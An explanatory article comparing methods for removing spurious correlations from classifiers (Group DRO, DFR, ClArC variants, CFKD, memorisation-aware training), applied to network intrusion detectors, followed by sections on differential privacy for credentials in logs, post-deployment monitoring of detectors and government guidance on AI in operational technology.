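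Distributionally robust optimisation replaces average error with the worst error over a set of possible data distributions. Its most common form, Group DRO, looks for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of (max over g of L(g, θ)),

where L(g, θ) is the average training error in group g. In practice the algorithm updates the model on all groups at once and keeps raising the weight of those with high error. One version adds a correction proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples, so that a group of 8 receives seven times the correction of a group of 392. It still needs a strong penalty on large weights, or an early stop, to prevent the model from memorising the rare group.

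Invariant risk minimisation uses environments, such as different sites or recording campaigns, instead of groups. It is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If an address is associated with attacks at one site and ordinary backups at another, no single rule about it works at both, so the method should discard it. But if the same laboratory machine launched the attacks at every site, its address would predict attacks at all of them, and the method would probably keep it.

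### Few examples and uncertain groups

Developers usually test such methods on large datasets with hundreds of examples in the rarest group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five methods with much less data, using 18-layer image classifiers on nine versions of five image tasks. In eight of the nine versions, the rare groups had 8 images for training and 2 for choosing the best settings. One task was to recognise cancer in tissue samples whose colour revealed which hospital they came from.

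Every method started from the same biased model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the cue and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images just enough to reverse the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

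The table averages their results over the nine versions, with true group labels for the methods that need them.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

There is reason for caution about CFKD's lead. Unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher, a second model that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data. They meant the teacher to stand in for a human expert, but judging an artificially altered network flow would be much harder for an analyst than judging an altered image would be for a doctor. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. The method doesn't always help; on one version of the cancer task, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered the worst group's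 accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage. DFR works best with data that the original model never trained on, but here it had to reuse training images. The model had usually memorised all 32, so its error on them was close to zero, leaving DFR almost nothing to correct. On the one task with 93 images per group, DFR raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 percent.

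The results were worse when the researchers inferred the group labels instead of using the true ones. To infer them, they clustered maps of which parts of the input had influenced the network. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine versions, nearly always by drawing the clusters by hand, already knowing which cue to look for. In one case the clusters separated a few tissue images with a black bar across them, a different accidental feature of the data. With inferred labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on one medical task was 68.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the uncorrected model.

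Choosing settings was nearly as difficult. Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so a version of a model can look best by luck. A company with ten recorded examples of a rare attack would have the same problem.

### Learning from held-out mistakes

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* proposes memorisation-aware training (MAT), which needs no group labels. Two helper networks each train on half of the data and then predict the labels of the other half. Neither can have memorised the examples it predicts, so its mistakes tend to fall on the exceptions to whatever simple rule it has learned.

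The main model trains on all the data with those predictions added to its own scores:

training error = loss(softmax(f(x) + ln p(x)), y),

where f(x) is the main model's scores for each label, p(x) is the helper's adjusted probabilities, and softmax converts scores to probabilities. Suppose the helper is 90 percent sure that a harmless flow from the laboratory machine is an attack. The addition puts the main model 2.2 points behind on the correct answer (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1), and it must find that much extra evidence that the flow is harmless. For a real attack from the same machine, the helper has already supplied most of the answer, so the main model gains little by learning the address. Once training ends, the model works without the addition.

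The method's developers tested it on photographs and text. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Task | Ordinary training, no group labels | MAT, no group labels | Group DRO, full group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| Celebrities' hair | 54.3% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.9% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Abusive comments | 67.2% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

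MAT roughly matched Group DRO on three tasks but hardly helped on the comments task, where an earlier method that infers groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes reached 72.2 percent. Average accuracy fell by about three points on the hair and sentence tasks and rose on the other two.

Group DRO's result on celebrities' hair also depends heavily on the amount of data. Delzer and Bender used photographs from the same collection, again with gender as the cue, but trained on only 800 of them, and Group DRO reached 39 to 43 percent in the worst group. They also applied the method to a model that was already trained instead of using it from the start, so the shortage of examples may not explain the whole gap.

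Network records would pose two difficulties. First, if flows from one session fell into both halves, the helpers could recognise near-copies, and memorisation could affect their predictions. Each session should therefore go entirely into one half. Second, if every attack came from the laboratory machine and every harmless flow from elsewhere, the helpers would make no mistakes that revealed the spurious correlation. DFR and Group DRO also fail in that case, because some groups are empty. Someone then has to create or collect the missing examples, or the team has to remove the field.

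Another approach removes examples instead of giving some of them more influence. NC State's *Diagnosing Defective Data When Developing AI Models* describes a data-pruning method by Varun Mulchandani and Jung-Eun Kim that works even when nobody knows the cue. The university's announcement presents this as a first, but MAT appeared earlier and also works without knowledge of the cue. The announcement gives no figures for comparison.

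### Protecting secrets in the training data

None of these training methods is designed to stop a model from memorising a password. The most direct defence is to delete credentials from the logs before training. Removing duplicate log lines helps with any credentials that are missed, because models reproduce repeated text far more often, but the company would have to mask timestamps first so that repeated lines match.

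Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible models, training must satisfy

Pr(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model from D′ is in S) + δ.

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent, apart from δ. The usual training procedure achieves this by capping each record's influence on every update and then adding random noise.

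The guarantee weakens for a secret that appears in many records. If a script logs a password on 30 nights, the effective ε for that password is 30 times as large. An ε of 0.1 becomes 3, and the permitted change grows from 11 percent to a factor of about 20. Removing duplicates and training privately therefore work better together than separately.

Accuracy falls most on rare events, as Feldman's argument about memorisation implies, because limiting the influence of one record also limits what a detector can learn from the only recorded case of an attack.

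### What detectors lose with their cues

Most remedies remove information that may have been useful to the model. In Roy and Minu's audit, most detectors stopped catching any DNS beaconing once they were limited to behavioural features. A team that removed the other fields would need another way to detect beaconing, such as counting repeated requests over time.

Wang and colleagues make a similar point about server names. A name is a reasonable way to recognise an application, but malware authors can change the names they use. The researchers would even keep addresses in some settings, such as an industrial plant, where a new address is informative because the same machines talk to one another for years. Addresses would be a poor guide in an office where visitors' laptops come and go.

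Timestamps and addresses mostly identify the network they came from, but a team can sometimes extract information from them that could help on a new network. It can replace a timestamp with the time since the last packet, or an address with whether the company has seen that address before.

### Checks after installation

Even a careful test uses past records, so a company also needs ways to notice failures once a detector is in use. It can run a new detector beside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new one's alerts, then investigate the cases where they disagree. This will reveal many false alarms and some attacks that only one of them caught, but not attacks that both missed. In the background example, the detector misses one attack a day among almost 999,000 harmless events that it doesn't flag. An analyst who checked 10,000 of the day's unflagged events at random would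 have about a 1 percent chance of finding the attack.

Planted events solve part of that problem. For example, a security team could launch 20 harmless imitations of attacks each month and investigate whenever the detector catches fewer than 15. If the detector's true recall is still 90 percent, it will fall below that threshold by chance about once in 90 months. If recall has dropped to 50 percent, the team has about a 98 percent chance of noticing each month. The daily number of alerts would hardly change after such a drop.

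The imitations must vary in machine, tool and time of day, or the detector may pass the test by recognising the team's own equipment. The team should also keep the imitations out of later training data, where they would introduce a new collection artefact.

A drift check compares recent inputs with the training data, perhaps using the divergence that Wang and colleagues calculated for window sizes. It needs no labels, so it can run every day. But it only detects changes in the inputs, not whether they make the detector less accurate. A new office with a slower connection could set it off without affecting the detector. And if attackers moved to an address that the company's backups already used, the mix of addresses might hardly change, even though traffic to that address could now be part of an attack.

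A fallback rule determines what happens when one of these checks fails. For example, traffic might go to a simpler detector, or analysts might review certain alerts by hand. The company should test the fallback too, since a detector as simple as Arp and colleagues' packet counter might fail on a busier network.

Government agencies recommend similar measures for operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners in five other countries tell operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. Operators who choose AI should test it continuously, monitor it for drift, provide failsafes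 and include it in their incident response plans. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

This is official advice rather than experimental evidence, and some parts are better supported than others. Several re-tests of published detectors support the advice to test under new conditions. Drift is well documented in Google Flu Trends and in the traffic models that failed after the handshake changed. Those cases show that monitoring is needed, but they don't show how well any particular drift check works. The calculations above for parallel running and planted events rely on assumed rates, and a real detector might respond differently to imitations than to real attacks.

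CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators may miss a danger if the AI misses it, and suggest training staff to check its output against something independent, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In Bono's trial, analysts missed more malicious emails when they saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict. This is some direct evidence for the agencies' advice, and gives a plant some reason to have its operators take their own reading before they look at the model's.
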